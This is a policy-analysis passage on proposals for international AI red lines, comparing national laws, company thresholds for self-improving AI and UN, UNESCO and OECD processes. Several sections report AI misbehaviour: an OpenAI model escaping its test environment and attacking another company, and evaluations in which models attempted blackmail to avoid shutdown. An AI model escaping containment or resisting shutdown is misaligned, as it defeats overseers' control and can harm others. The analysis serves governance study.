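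Respondents were divided on whether civil society was an effective counterweight to concentrated power, with 41 calling it very or somewhat effective and 36 seeing limited or no effectiveness. Yet they ranked it last in influence among the actors in AI governance, behind technology companies and regulators in rich countries. They may have thought their groups were useful locally but powerless internationally. Only eight had taken part in international negotiations, while 42 worked through academic partnerships.

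The main barriers were a lack of money and technical expertise, and poor coordination. They probably affect surveys on red lines too. An organisation without staff who follow AI policy is unlikely to receive a ten-day ranking survey through a professional network, or to have time to answer it. The Global Network Initiative reported that participants at a Geneva event wanted red lines to draw on the knowledge of affected communities. A random sample of the public would rarely include enough asylum seekers or welfare claimants to analyse separately, so researchers would have to seek them out and ask which uses of AI they want to forbid.

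## Comparing proposed red lines with existing rules

Researchers compare proposed red lines with what governments and companies have already agreed to forbid, at least on paper. They collect laws, treaties and company policies, break them into separate provisions, and check which proposed red lines each provision matches. Campaigners can cite these matches as precedents in negotiations. A proposed red line that matches no provision points to a gap in existing rules, though lawmakers may have left it there on purpose.

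The simplest way to make the comparison is to list existing texts. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does this on its website to show that campaigners are not "starting from scratch", citing texts that include UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and America's AI Action Plan. Some of the texts it lists are weak precedents for red lines. The Action Plan's call for better ways to evaluate AI could help someone set thresholds, but it doesn't prohibit anything. The campaign also counts the Beijing statement and the Universal Guidelines, which are proposals.

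Researchers use different criteria for what counts as a precedent. The campaign cites the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a binding precedent. Schwab and colleagues left it out of their 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions because it covers AI in general and mentions neither loss of control nor help with CBRN weapons.

### How the twenty-jurisdiction study worked

The study covers 20 jurisdictions: the European Union, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. None hosts a company known to have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations or more. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere come closest. The team chose the jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read, so the results do not represent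 every country outside the United States and China.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same search terms everywhere. They accepted only original texts. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions dealt with risks specific to such models. Any provision on loss of control or CBRN uplift automatically met the second test. The team excluded military and national security rules, nearly all voluntary company commitments, and court rulings.

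This left 101 documents, including laws, unpassed bills, guidance and strategies. The researchers recorded who each relevant section binds, how forceful its wording is, and whether it names a way to detect breaches. The AI model Claude found many of the passages and suggested how to classify them, and a researcher checked each suggestion against the source. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The result was 382 provisions, 127 of which prohibit something, and 205 confirmed absences, meaning that a completed search found nothing.

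People from the Global Call took part in the study. Caio Machado of The Future Society helped to design the method. Of the campaign's two lead organisers, Segerie helped to verify findings and Niki Iliadis, also of The Future Society, gave feedback. Their involvement does not seem to have tilted the results in the campaign's favour, since the study concludes that national rules could supply little of the material for an international agreement. It may have influenced the questions, because the study took its definition of a red line from the Global Call and its lists of domains from the campaign's workshops.

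### Which domains the rules cover

About 55 of the 127 prohibitions (43 per cent) fit one of the six domains that the Global Call's organisers drew from their workshops. Schwab and colleagues give exact counts for only some of the domains.

| Domain | Prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Mass manipulation | One of the largest groups |
| Children's safety | One of the largest groups |
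| Loss of control | A small group, nearly three-quarters of it from the UAE |
| CBRN weapons | 1 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 0 |
| Autonomous weapons | Not examined, because the study excluded military rules |

The study counted only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so the two nearly empty rows leave out broader laws that can also apply. A ban on producing nerve agents applies whether or not the chemist used a chatbot, and ordinary computer crime laws can apply to a hacker who uses AI. These countries mostly lack a rule that would stop a company from releasing a model able to help with such acts.

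Governments do address these dangers. Among the provisions on assessing risk, 11 cover CBRN weapons, 11 cover loss of control and 21 cover cyber risks. Authorities are willing to ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but they almost never forbid such a model.

Even when several jurisdictions address the same danger, their wording has little in common. On loss of control, ethics guidance in the UAE says that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales uses limits on self-replication and switches that stop a system immediately. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes an obligation not to proceed. No two of these share a threshold, so together they give diplomats no common text to start from.

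The comparison also showed that the list of six domains has no domain for mass surveillance, which the Global Call names among its examples of red lines. The longer list from the London session at the Athens Roundtable includes human rights and justice, which covers 15 prohibitions, 12 on surveillance and three on AI replacing judges' decisions. Nine of the 12 surveillance prohibitions fit none of the six domains. Eight of those nine come from Article 5 of the EU AI Act, and Schwab and colleagues describe them as the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample.

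Using the London list raises coverage of the prohibitions from 43 to 54 per cent, so the campaign's summary leaves out some of its strongest precedents. Even on the longer list, nearly half of the prohibitions fall outside every domain, so lawmakers have also been forbidding many things that the workshops did not list.

### Laws about uses, proposals about capabilities

Schwab and colleagues' main finding is that these jurisdictions mostly limit what people do with AI, while the international debate is mostly about what AI systems can do. Prohibitions on uses outnumber those on capabilities by 90 to 24. The ratio is even higher in binding law, which contains about half of the prohibitions on uses (roughly 45) but only a fifth of those on capabilities (roughly five).

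Nineteen of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the UAE, Australia and India. The UAE has the most, but its only binding provisions in the study are two data protection rules that apply in a financial free zone in Dubai. No prohibition in any of the twenty jurisdictions specifies the capability level at which it takes effect, although campaigners and scientists have discussed such thresholds for years.

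The study's explanation is that lawmakers add prohibitions where an older law already forbids the conduct. A parliament that has outlawed images of child abuse can amend that law to cover AI-generated images. It has no comparable law to amend if it wants to prohibit models that can find unknown software flaws. These jurisdictions also govern models that foreign companies built, and their regulators can reach businesses that deploy, buy or distribute AI locally more easily than they can reach those developers.

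The contrast between existing law and proposed red lines is slightly overstated. Schwab and colleagues describe the Global Call as built around capabilities, but most of its examples concern uses, and rights groups have mainly asked for bans on uses. Law and proposals differ most on catastrophic risks. Campaigners against facial recognition can cite binding law in Europe, but those who want to prohibit self-replicating AI can cite mostly guidance.

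Government purchasing rules are one way to set requirements for the model itself. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to go through checks before release and again after a major update. It applies only to companies that sell to the government, and it requires evidence instead of banning a capability. But a large buyer could use the same procedure to refuse models that fail a particular safety test, without waiting for a treaty.

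### Rules without anyone to enforce them

A prohibition can be a good precedent in a negotiation even if nobody enforces it at home. In the study, 56 per cent of prohibitions do not specify who would notice a breach. Texts that do specify a method of detection usually rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself.

Absolute bans, which most resemble red lines, are the least likely to specify how a breach would be detected, and 27 of the 39 specify no method. Many are in criminal statutes or ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to a company's reputation. Conditional bans more often belong to a regulatory system that already has inspectors. Eleven jurisdictions have set up an AI safety institute or a similar testing body, but none of these bodies is assigned to monitor a prohibition. Only the EU's AI Office can act on what an evaluation finds.

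A law that does not say how violations will be detected may still be useful. Laws against burglary do not usually explain how the police will learn of a break-in, but the victim is likely to report it. A dangerous capability inside a company's unreleased model, however, may be invisible to everyone outside the company.

Schwab and colleagues examined what the texts require, not what happens in practice. Their interviews suggest that a rule's legal status can also make it look weaker than it is. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, industry at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on transparency, but chatbots on commercial websites there now identify themselves as AI. The Global Call's examples of possible red lines include a ban on undisclosed impersonation of humans, and Chile seems to have achieved part of this with a recommendation.

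Counting how many jurisdictions have a rule also doesn't show whether the rule is wise. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, 15 describe the model or the content it produces, without any measurable limit. Schwab and colleagues consider this a poor basis for cooperation because it gives governments no shared number or register to agree on. Similarly, the shortage of rules on capabilities is weak evidence that such rules would be a mistake.

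### The Strategic Foresight Group's four categories

A more optimistic comparison came out while the twenty-jurisdiction study was under way. Strategic Foresight Group, a research group based in Mumbai, launched *The Essential Convergence* (2026) in Geneva on 6 July 2026. It discusses jurisdictions including the United States and China, which Schwab and colleagues left out, as well as the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the UAE, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026). ICT4Peace is a foundation that co-hosted the launch.

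The group found four categories of extreme risk recurring across policy frameworks and scientific warnings:

- offensive cyber capabilities, including the risks of using AI in nuclear early warning and decision-making
- help with developing biological and chemical weapons
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

According to ICT4Peace's summary of the argument, these risks are hard to contain within borders, can escalate quickly and may spread between sectors, so a regulatory failure in one country could harm all the others. The categories match four of the Global Call's six domains. They also match the four concerns on the Inter-Parliamentary Union's event page, but the union's secretary general spoke at the launch, so the two lists may not be independent.

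The agreement the group describes is mostly about safeguards. Governments are adopting pre-release tests, protection for the weights of advanced models, and systems for reporting incidents. The group proposes to turn these into a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, a set of minimum safeguards against weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control. It also suggests that countries without leading AI companies use their markets, purchasing and minerals as leverage. The compact would set conditions for developing dangerous systems, which is less strict than a red line.

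Some of the evidence for convergence seems weaker when compared with the provision-level study. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article about the report, mentions that Brazil and South Korea have passed laws. But Schwab and colleagues found that Brazil's general AI bill was still in committee after three years, and that the rules in force there dealt with crime, courts and elections. South Korea has a general AI law, but its risk assessment duties don't mention any catastrophic danger. They found nothing relevant in South Africa because the government had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April.

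Both studies can be right, because governments may worry about the same dangers and still forbid very few of them. The Strategic Foresight Group's findings suggest that diplomats could agree on an agenda, but they are much weaker evidence that states are ready to accept common prohibitions.

Even an apparently simple compute threshold is difficult for countries to agree on. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, said countries could agree to treat models as high-risk once their training compute reaches a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. South Korea's is 10²⁶, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed risky in the EU but fall below South Korea's threshold.

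### Company thresholds for self-improving AI

CeSIA wants to compare company safety frameworks in the same way and merge their thresholds, so that campaigners can say every major developer already supports a minimum red line. In November 2025 it suggested starting with AI that improves itself, and quoted OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds.

OpenAI's threshold could be met in two ways. One was an AI agent that works as a "superhuman" research scientist. The other was a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (about four weeks), with that pace continuing for several months.

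Anthropic set its threshold at two years of average progress in one year. It measured progress by effective training compute, which counts more efficient training methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

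The companies chose different measures, baselines and speeds. To compare only the speeds, suppose that both baselines represent the same normal pace of progress and that three months counts as "several".

| Pace of progress over 12 months | Normal progress achieved | Crosses OpenAI's line? | Crosses Anthropic's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice normal all year | 24 months | No | Yes |
| Four times normal all year | 48 months | No | Yes |
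| Five times normal for 3 months, then normal | 15 + 9 = 24 months | Yes | Just |

On these assumptions, the only rule that both companies support is OpenAI's more permissive one. A company could quadruple the pace of AI progress indefinitely without breaking that rule. If negotiators chose Anthropic's rule instead, they could not claim that OpenAI had already accepted it.

The real baselines make merging even harder, because there is no agreed way to convert a "generation" of models into effective compute, and each company decides what to call a new generation.

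Anthropic has also changed its threshold since CeSIA quoted it. It rewrote its framework in February 2026 and had issued four more versions by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its threshold is reached if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance at twice their earlier pace and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

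Anthropic has replaced the thousandfold figure with an example in which the baseline is ninefold growth a year, so double the pace would be 81-fold growth. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the doubling refers to progress in capabilities, because some readers had thought it meant researchers' productivity. The distinction is important because twice as much research effort may produce less than twice as much progress.

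The new test about replacing researchers is closer to OpenAI's "superhuman" scientist, but the consequences of crossing the two lines differ more. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, even if the company does not plan to release the model. For self-improvement, the text that CeSIA quoted would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

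Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no such automatic halt. The company plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, strengthen its security and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but will not commit to following them alone, because a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones in the lead. Some of its commitments depend on its competitors doing the same. Campaigners therefore cannot cite the policy as a precedent for a prohibition, but they can use it to argue for a rule that binds every developer at once.

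OpenAI's promise to halt is also less definite than it sounds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 text, points out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework does not explain what makes a research scientist "superhuman". It also notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement.

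OpenAI's threshold for cyber capabilities shows how much this vagueness matters. In July 2026, one of its models got onto the open internet and attacked another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported a disagreement about whether the incident met the Critical level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if it did not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. Another view was that the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

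On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the threshold. The company said the evidence and the July incident had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent. In another announcement, OpenAI said that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI's own leaders, with advice from an internal safety group.

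## How proposals reach UNESCO, the OECD and the United Nations

Companies can rewrite their own thresholds, so campaigners also take proposed red lines to intergovernmental bodies. This can have three kinds of result. Officials may accept a written submission or give campaigners time to speak. They may cite the proposals in a speech or report. Or governments may change the wording of an agreed text. Campaigners tend to count all three as progress, but only a changed text gives people something to hold a government to later. It is also the hardest result to trace to a campaign, because a new phrase in a UN document can come from many sources at once.

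### UNESCO's network

UNESCO launched its Global Civil Society Organizations and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy on 26 June 2025, at a forum in Bangkok. Globethics (2025), a founding member, expected the network to share research and help its members shape international AI standards. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* reports that UNESCO set up a second network at the same forum, for the authorities that supervise AI. Persuading those authorities may be one of the more useful things the civil society network can do, because they have legal powers in their own countries and it has none.

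UNESCO admitted Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, to its Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics in July 2025. The group's *MRA Joins UNESCO’s Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics* describes the network's aims as promoting the role of civil society and universities in AI governance, helping them work together, and giving them a lasting platform based on human rights. Members help set the detailed objectives.

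A Coordination Group of 12 people leads the network, and a UNESCO official, Achim Rosemann, coordinates it. The group's members come from countries including Morocco, Mexico, Chile, Egypt and India. Three of them have links to earlier work on red lines. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society is one of the Global Call's lead organisers. Axel Dauchez founded Make.org, which helped run the consultation before the Paris summit. Constance de Leusse heads a technology centre at Sciences Po, which took part in the same consultation. Because of these links, an endorsement of the campaign's red lines by the network would be weaker evidence of independent agreement than its worldwide membership suggests.

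The network has a subgroup on international AI red lines, which holds dialogues at events and studies earlier proposals. The Global Call's workshops contributed to its work. The subgroup has a much lower profile than the campaign, and neither Globethics nor Media Rights Agenda mentions it in their descriptions of the network. The Future Society's *Niki Iliadis* describes Iliadis as in charge of the organisation's dealings with UNESCO, the OECD and the UN, which would make her an obvious person to lead the subgroup. She sits on the Coordination Group, but that does not show that she leads the subgroup. The subgroup's existence suggests that UNESCO will host a discussion of red lines, but it is weaker evidence that the discussion has changed anything.

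UNESCO's member states do not have to follow the network's advice or even reply to it. An idea from the subgroup would become a UNESCO text only if governments took it up and the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, adopted it. The Future Society reports that participants in the London session at the Athens Roundtable saw a more modest role for such networks, valuing them for keeping attention on the subject, finding evidence and passing concerns on to governments.

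Even people who help to run the network doubt that officials listen enough. In April 2026, the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, whose co-director sits on the Coordination Group, complained of a "prominent lack of participation" by the Global South. Its *Intervention at UNESCO on AI Governance* (2026) attributes this to a few countries, whose corporate interests mostly guide the discussion and which then press others to copy their models.

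### The sentence UNESCO's members have already accepted

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which predates the network, is the strongest material available to the subgroup. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", without the exceptions that weaken the EU AI Act's rules on facial recognition. All 193 member states at the time adopted the Recommendation, including China and the United Kingdom.

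The Recommendation does not define social scoring or mass surveillance. The British government can argue that live facial recognition in London is not mass surveillance because the police use it in chosen places and delete most of the data. Other governments could make similar arguments about much larger systems.

A "should" in a UNESCO recommendation is not legally binding, whereas a convention binds the states that ratify it. Governments must submit a recommendation to their competent national authorities and report on what they have done about it, but UNESCO cannot punish them if they ignore it.

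One of the network's purposes is to help put the Recommendation into practice, so its members could ask each government which of its systems count as social scoring and publish the answers. They would have less support for seeking a ban on self-replicating AI, which the Recommendation does not mention.

The United States, which hosts most of the leading AI developers, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. After that, even UNESCO's non-binding recommendations will no longer be addressed to the US government.

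UNESCO has heard from campaigners, but its text containing two red lines did not result from the network's work, because governments agreed the text more than three years before the network existed.

### The OECD's definitions and incident records

Governments are unlikely to adopt a prohibition at the OECD, but lawmakers copy its definitions. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows one that the OECD revised in 2023. If the OECD defined "unauthorised self-replication" equally carefully, a parliament that wanted to ban it could start from that wording. Participants in London considered the OECD essential for work on shared vocabularies, classifications and comparable ways to enforce red lines.

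Outsiders can contribute to OECD definitions through the organisation's expert groups, including those under the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that merged with the OECD's own AI work in 2024. Iliadis belongs to a GPAI group on innovation and commercialisation, which is not closely related to red lines. A civil society advisory council also gives its views to the OECD committee on digital policy. The expert groups and the council only advise member governments, which normally decide by consensus, so a single government can block a definition.

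The OECD's work on AI incidents is closer to the campaign's needs. The Future Society helped run a workshop on it with GPAI and OECD experts in November 2025, a few weeks before the London session. The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system has led to harm, from a hazard, in which it could plausibly do so. For example, if a model gives a user accurate instructions for making a toxin, the event is a hazard if the user does nothing with them and an incident if the user follows them and poisons someone.

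Records of hazards would be the more useful kind for catastrophic risks, but the OECD's public monitor relies on news reports, and journalists seldom hear about near-misses inside companies. The monitor will therefore probably contain many reports of deepfakes and few of failed attempts at self-replication.

The OECD's AI website also published *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* in September 2025, the month the Global Call began. The OECD disclaims the opinions of outside contributors, so publication shows only that campaigners were heard.

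The closest the OECD's AI Principles come to a red line is a provision, added in 2024, that mechanisms should be in place "as appropriate" to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm. It resembles the termination obligation in the 2018 Universal Guidelines, but "as appropriate" makes it weaker. The drafters may not have taken the idea from The Public Voice, since engineers have long wanted to be able to switch machines off.

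### How the Global Dialogue works

UN member states agreed to create the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2024. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the General Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, three days after the Global Call was launched. The first full meeting was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

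The resolution makes the Dialogue a forum for discussing cooperation and sharing experience. Governments do not negotiate a treaty there. The main written result is a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs, who in 2026 were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Campaigners who want to influence that text therefore have to persuade the co-chairs.

Organisations could send written submissions before the meeting. A presenter at the opening session put the total at about 1,600, according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. One question asked what outcomes would make the Dialogue a success. Answers were limited to 300 words, but officials would still have had 480,000 words to read on that question if all 1,600 contributors had used the full allowance. CCG, an Indian university research centre, and GNI, an alliance that works on free expression and privacy,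 used part of their joint answer to ask for better engagement with civil society (CCG and GNI, 2026).

The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) used its submission to "strongly advise" the Dialogue to issue recommendations on prohibited AI practices, which it called red lines. It also wanted human rights and gender equality to be a standing agenda item. Global Partners Digital (2026) argues that human rights law already requires red lines. Shortly before the meeting, it asked the co-chairs to include them in the official outcomes.

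### What speakers said in Geneva

The Dialogue gave some civil society groups more than short speaking slots. A government and an outside organisation jointly chaired each thematic session. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, and Linda Bonyo, founder of the African legal organisation Lawyers Hub, chaired the session on human rights. Jason Pielemeier, the head of the Global Network Initiative, spoke on the panel at a plenary session on the second day. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, he urged governments to adopt human rights law as their common framework and to set priorities by looking at the communities most at risk.

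According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities for the future. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, reports that panellists wanted human rights principles to become "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines".

This cited the idea but not any organisation's list. Agreeing on what the phrase should cover is still the hard part, and one exchange in the human rights session shows why. Morocco's digital minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, pointed out that an algorithm's effect on a child's psychology is difficult to measure or even notice, and asked how anyone could "audit our neurons", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*. Her objection applies to every proposed ban on manipulation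 that depends on proof of an effect. A ban on particular design features, such as prompts that encourage children to hide their conversations from their parents, would partly avoid this problem.

The High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, opened the same session. He compared AI with medicines, which can take 10 to 15 years to reach the market. He said human oversight should give an identified person the authority, competence, time and independence to change what a system does, and the power to stop it. This is more demanding than most definitions of meaningful human control, because it would rule out an operator who has the authority to intervene but only seconds to do so. Türk asked for "guardrails" and regulation. He did not use the phrase "red lines", but he did two months later.

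### The rights coalitions' session on red lines

The main event on red lines took place on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. The Global Digital Rights Coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Türk's office held a one-hour session at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. It was part of a day of meetings described in the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Only 19 of the 180 people who attended that day represented governments, while 70 came from civil society.

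The participants wanted to derive red lines from human rights law and apply them to AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human dignity. They also argued that the cumulative effect of surveillance or very large data centres, for instance, could make a practice objectionable even if a single case would not be. This is a sensible point about harm, but it is hard to reconcile with a red line. Basing a ban on human rights was supposed to make numerical thresholds unnecessary, yet if a few cameras are acceptable and a million are not, somebody has to choose a number in between.

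Participants also urged policymakers to act on the harms that rights groups have documented, without waiting for scientific consensus. That is reasonable for wrongful arrests and discriminatory welfare systems, but less helpful for dangers that have not yet caused documented harm, where most of the evidence comes from scientific assessment.

The session came too late to influence the speeches but could still influence the written outcome. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, described the summary and follow-up as the last of the Dialogue's three phases, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*.

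### The list that five coalitions sent to the co-chairs

Five civil society coalitions tried to use that last phase. On 31 July they published a joint account of the Dialogue, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), with recommendations for the co-chairs' summary. They wanted it to call for prohibitions or moratoriums on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights, and to name examples:

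- biometric mass surveillance
- social scoring that leads to harmful treatment
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI systems that "enable lethal force"
- AI that makes targeting decisions without meaningful human control
- AI that "meaningfully" increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats

The last item goes beyond what the 2021 coalition asked of the EU, which did not cover weapons of mass destruction.

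Some of the wording would cause trouble in a negotiation. A ban on AI that enables lethal force would cover the navigation system in a piloted aircraft, however much control the pilot had, so the next item, on human control, would be largely redundant. The coalitions may have meant the two items as one, about weapons without human control. "Meaningfully" is also a problem, as is "substantially" in the Beijing statement, because neither word comes with a figure.

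The coalitions also overstate their main precedent, a 2024 General Assembly resolution that they say explicitly calls for prohibitions or moratoriums. The Assembly actually asked states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. This is a good basis for a ban, but it leaves each government to decide which systems fail to comply, and the coalitions' list was meant to take that decision away from governments.

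The items on weapons faced a further obstacle because the General Assembly had confined the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI. The co-chairs could note that speakers had raised autonomous weapons, but governments that wanted to exclude the subject could object on procedural grounds.

### Complaints about access

The five coalitions praised the co-chairs and called the meeting an important start, but they complained about who could take part and what happened to their contributions. They said women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, some sessions discussed human rights far less than others, and governments and outside groups had few chances to talk directly.

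Many of the coalitions' requests are practical. They want help with visas, especially for people from the Global South. Bonyo had raised the same problem from the podium when she thanked participants from Africa and elsewhere who had struggled to reach Geneva. The coalitions also want organisers to confirm speakers in advance, announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead, and give people who attend but don't get to speak another way to contribute. These are small matters for a ministry with a permanent mission in Geneva, but a late programme change can mean a wasted trip for a group with two staff and money for one air fare.

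On 8 July, all four discussion groups in the session on the design of AI governance complained that UN processes do not show how outside contributions affect the results. Better access would not solve this problem. An organisation that sent in 300 words about red lines has no way to learn whether anyone read them. The co-chairs could fix much of this with little effort by publishing a table of the main requests, with a sentence on why each one did or did not reach the summary.

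The size of the event makes such a record more important. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 outside organisations. With so many contributors, nearly any sentence in the summary will match something one of them asked for.

### What the co-chairs' summary agreed on

The co-chairs published their summary after the coalitions had sent their recommendations. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a description by the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw emerging agreement, none of which mentions red lines.

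| What the five coalitions wanted in the summary | Nearest point among the four areas of agreement |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions or moratoriums on AI with unacceptable risks | None |
| Recognition that human rights law already applies to AI | Consideration of human rights throughout the AI life cycle, especially the protection of children |
| A precautionary approach to developing and deploying AI | Weighing AI's opportunities against its risks |
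| Cooperation on gaps in liability law | Stronger international cooperation in general |

The second row is at most a partial success for the coalitions, because phrases about human rights and the AI life cycle were common in UN texts before the Dialogue, and considering human rights is much weaker than recognising that the law already applies. The emphasis on children is more specific and matches one of the Global Call's six domains, but governments had their own reasons for it. At the meeting, Canada described a proposed law that would keep chatbots away from children until the makers had shown that the chatbots were safe.

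If red lines appear elsewhere in the full summary, that would show only that speakers raised them, not that the co-chairs thought governments agreed on them. There is clear evidence that campaigners were heard at the Dialogue and that the Secretary-General used their central term, but no similar evidence that they changed the agreed conclusions.

### The scientific panel

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented a preliminary report on the first day of the Dialogue. The General Assembly asked the panel for assessments that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore describe how much a model helps someone make a weapon, but it is not supposed to tell governments to ban the model.

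This division of labour is sound in principle, since how much risk a society should tolerate is a value judgement. It also means that campaigners who expect the panel to endorse a list of red lines will be disappointed. Global Partners Digital more realistically asked that the panel prioritise evidence on red lines. For a proposed ban on AI helping people build biological weapons, the panel could collect studies of how much AI helps them and explain why the results differ. For a ban on mass surveillance, it could assess whether surveillance cameras reduce crime, which a court would need to know to judge whether the surveillance is necessary.

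The clearest citations so far are by civil society groups citing the panel. The five coalitions quote its doubts about whether existing liability law can hold multinational companies responsible for harm from AI. They also cite its warning that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality to support their request for a working group on the authenticity of online content. The liability finding helps the case for a red line, because penalties after the fact deter companies less if victims cannot show who was responsible, but neither finding identifies one.

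### Türk's call for red lines

On 7 September 2026, Türk told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that he shared industry concerns that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, as Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reported. He called on countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on international red lines. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations compete* (2026) adds that he wanted independent verification of AI safety.

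Including the supply chain was a clever choice, because a red line agreed only by the United States and China would depend on two rivals. Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines also have some influence over who can build advanced AI, and they might use it to support an agreement.

Türk's informal test was that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, noted that both had precedents. One of OpenAI's models had broken out of its test environment in July, and several laboratories had published evaluations in which models attempted something like blackmail, so companies had already built AI that was too powerful by Türk's standard.

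The test would need more work before it could serve as a legal rule. Whether a model escapes depends on how well it is contained as well as how capable it is, so the test could fail a fairly weak system at a careless company and pass a dangerous system at a careful one. Most of the blackmail in published evaluations happened in scenarios that researchers had invented to provoke it, so regulators would have to decide whether an attempt in a staged test counts as crossing the line. If it did not, the rule would apply only after a model had blackmailed someone outside a test.

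A week later, Türk followed the speech with a letter to governments and companies setting out his demands. El Balad's *مفوض الأمم المتحدة لحقوق الإنسان يطالب بإجراءات عاجلة لضبط الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that he wanted companies to restrict recursive self-improvement immediately, as a precaution, until safety research was complete. He wanted states that host the leading companies to require independent checks of what AI agents can do, reports of serious incidents during testing or use, and clear legal liability. He also said AI systems should never have legal personality, a position UNESCO's members had taken in 2021. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* adds that he asked companies to strengthen automated monitoring of their models and share what they learned from incidents.

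The restriction on self-improvement is a moratorium, and someone would have to decide when the research was complete.

### Did civil society persuade him?

Türk's office co-hosted the session on red lines on 8 July, and by September he was asking for them himself. The coalitions had access to his staff and may have made the term more familiar, but this doesn't prove that they prompted his request.

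But in his September speech, Türk's examples of excessive power were escape and resistance to shutdown, which are the concerns of scientists worried about loss of control. The coalitions had asked mainly for limits on surveillance, social scoring, manipulation and weapons. Recent events are a simpler explanation for the change. Between his two speeches, OpenAI confirmed that its model had escaped. By the time he sent the letter, a researcher had also resigned publicly from Anthropic over fears that AI could escape human control, and the company's chief executive had called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Arab News' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*.

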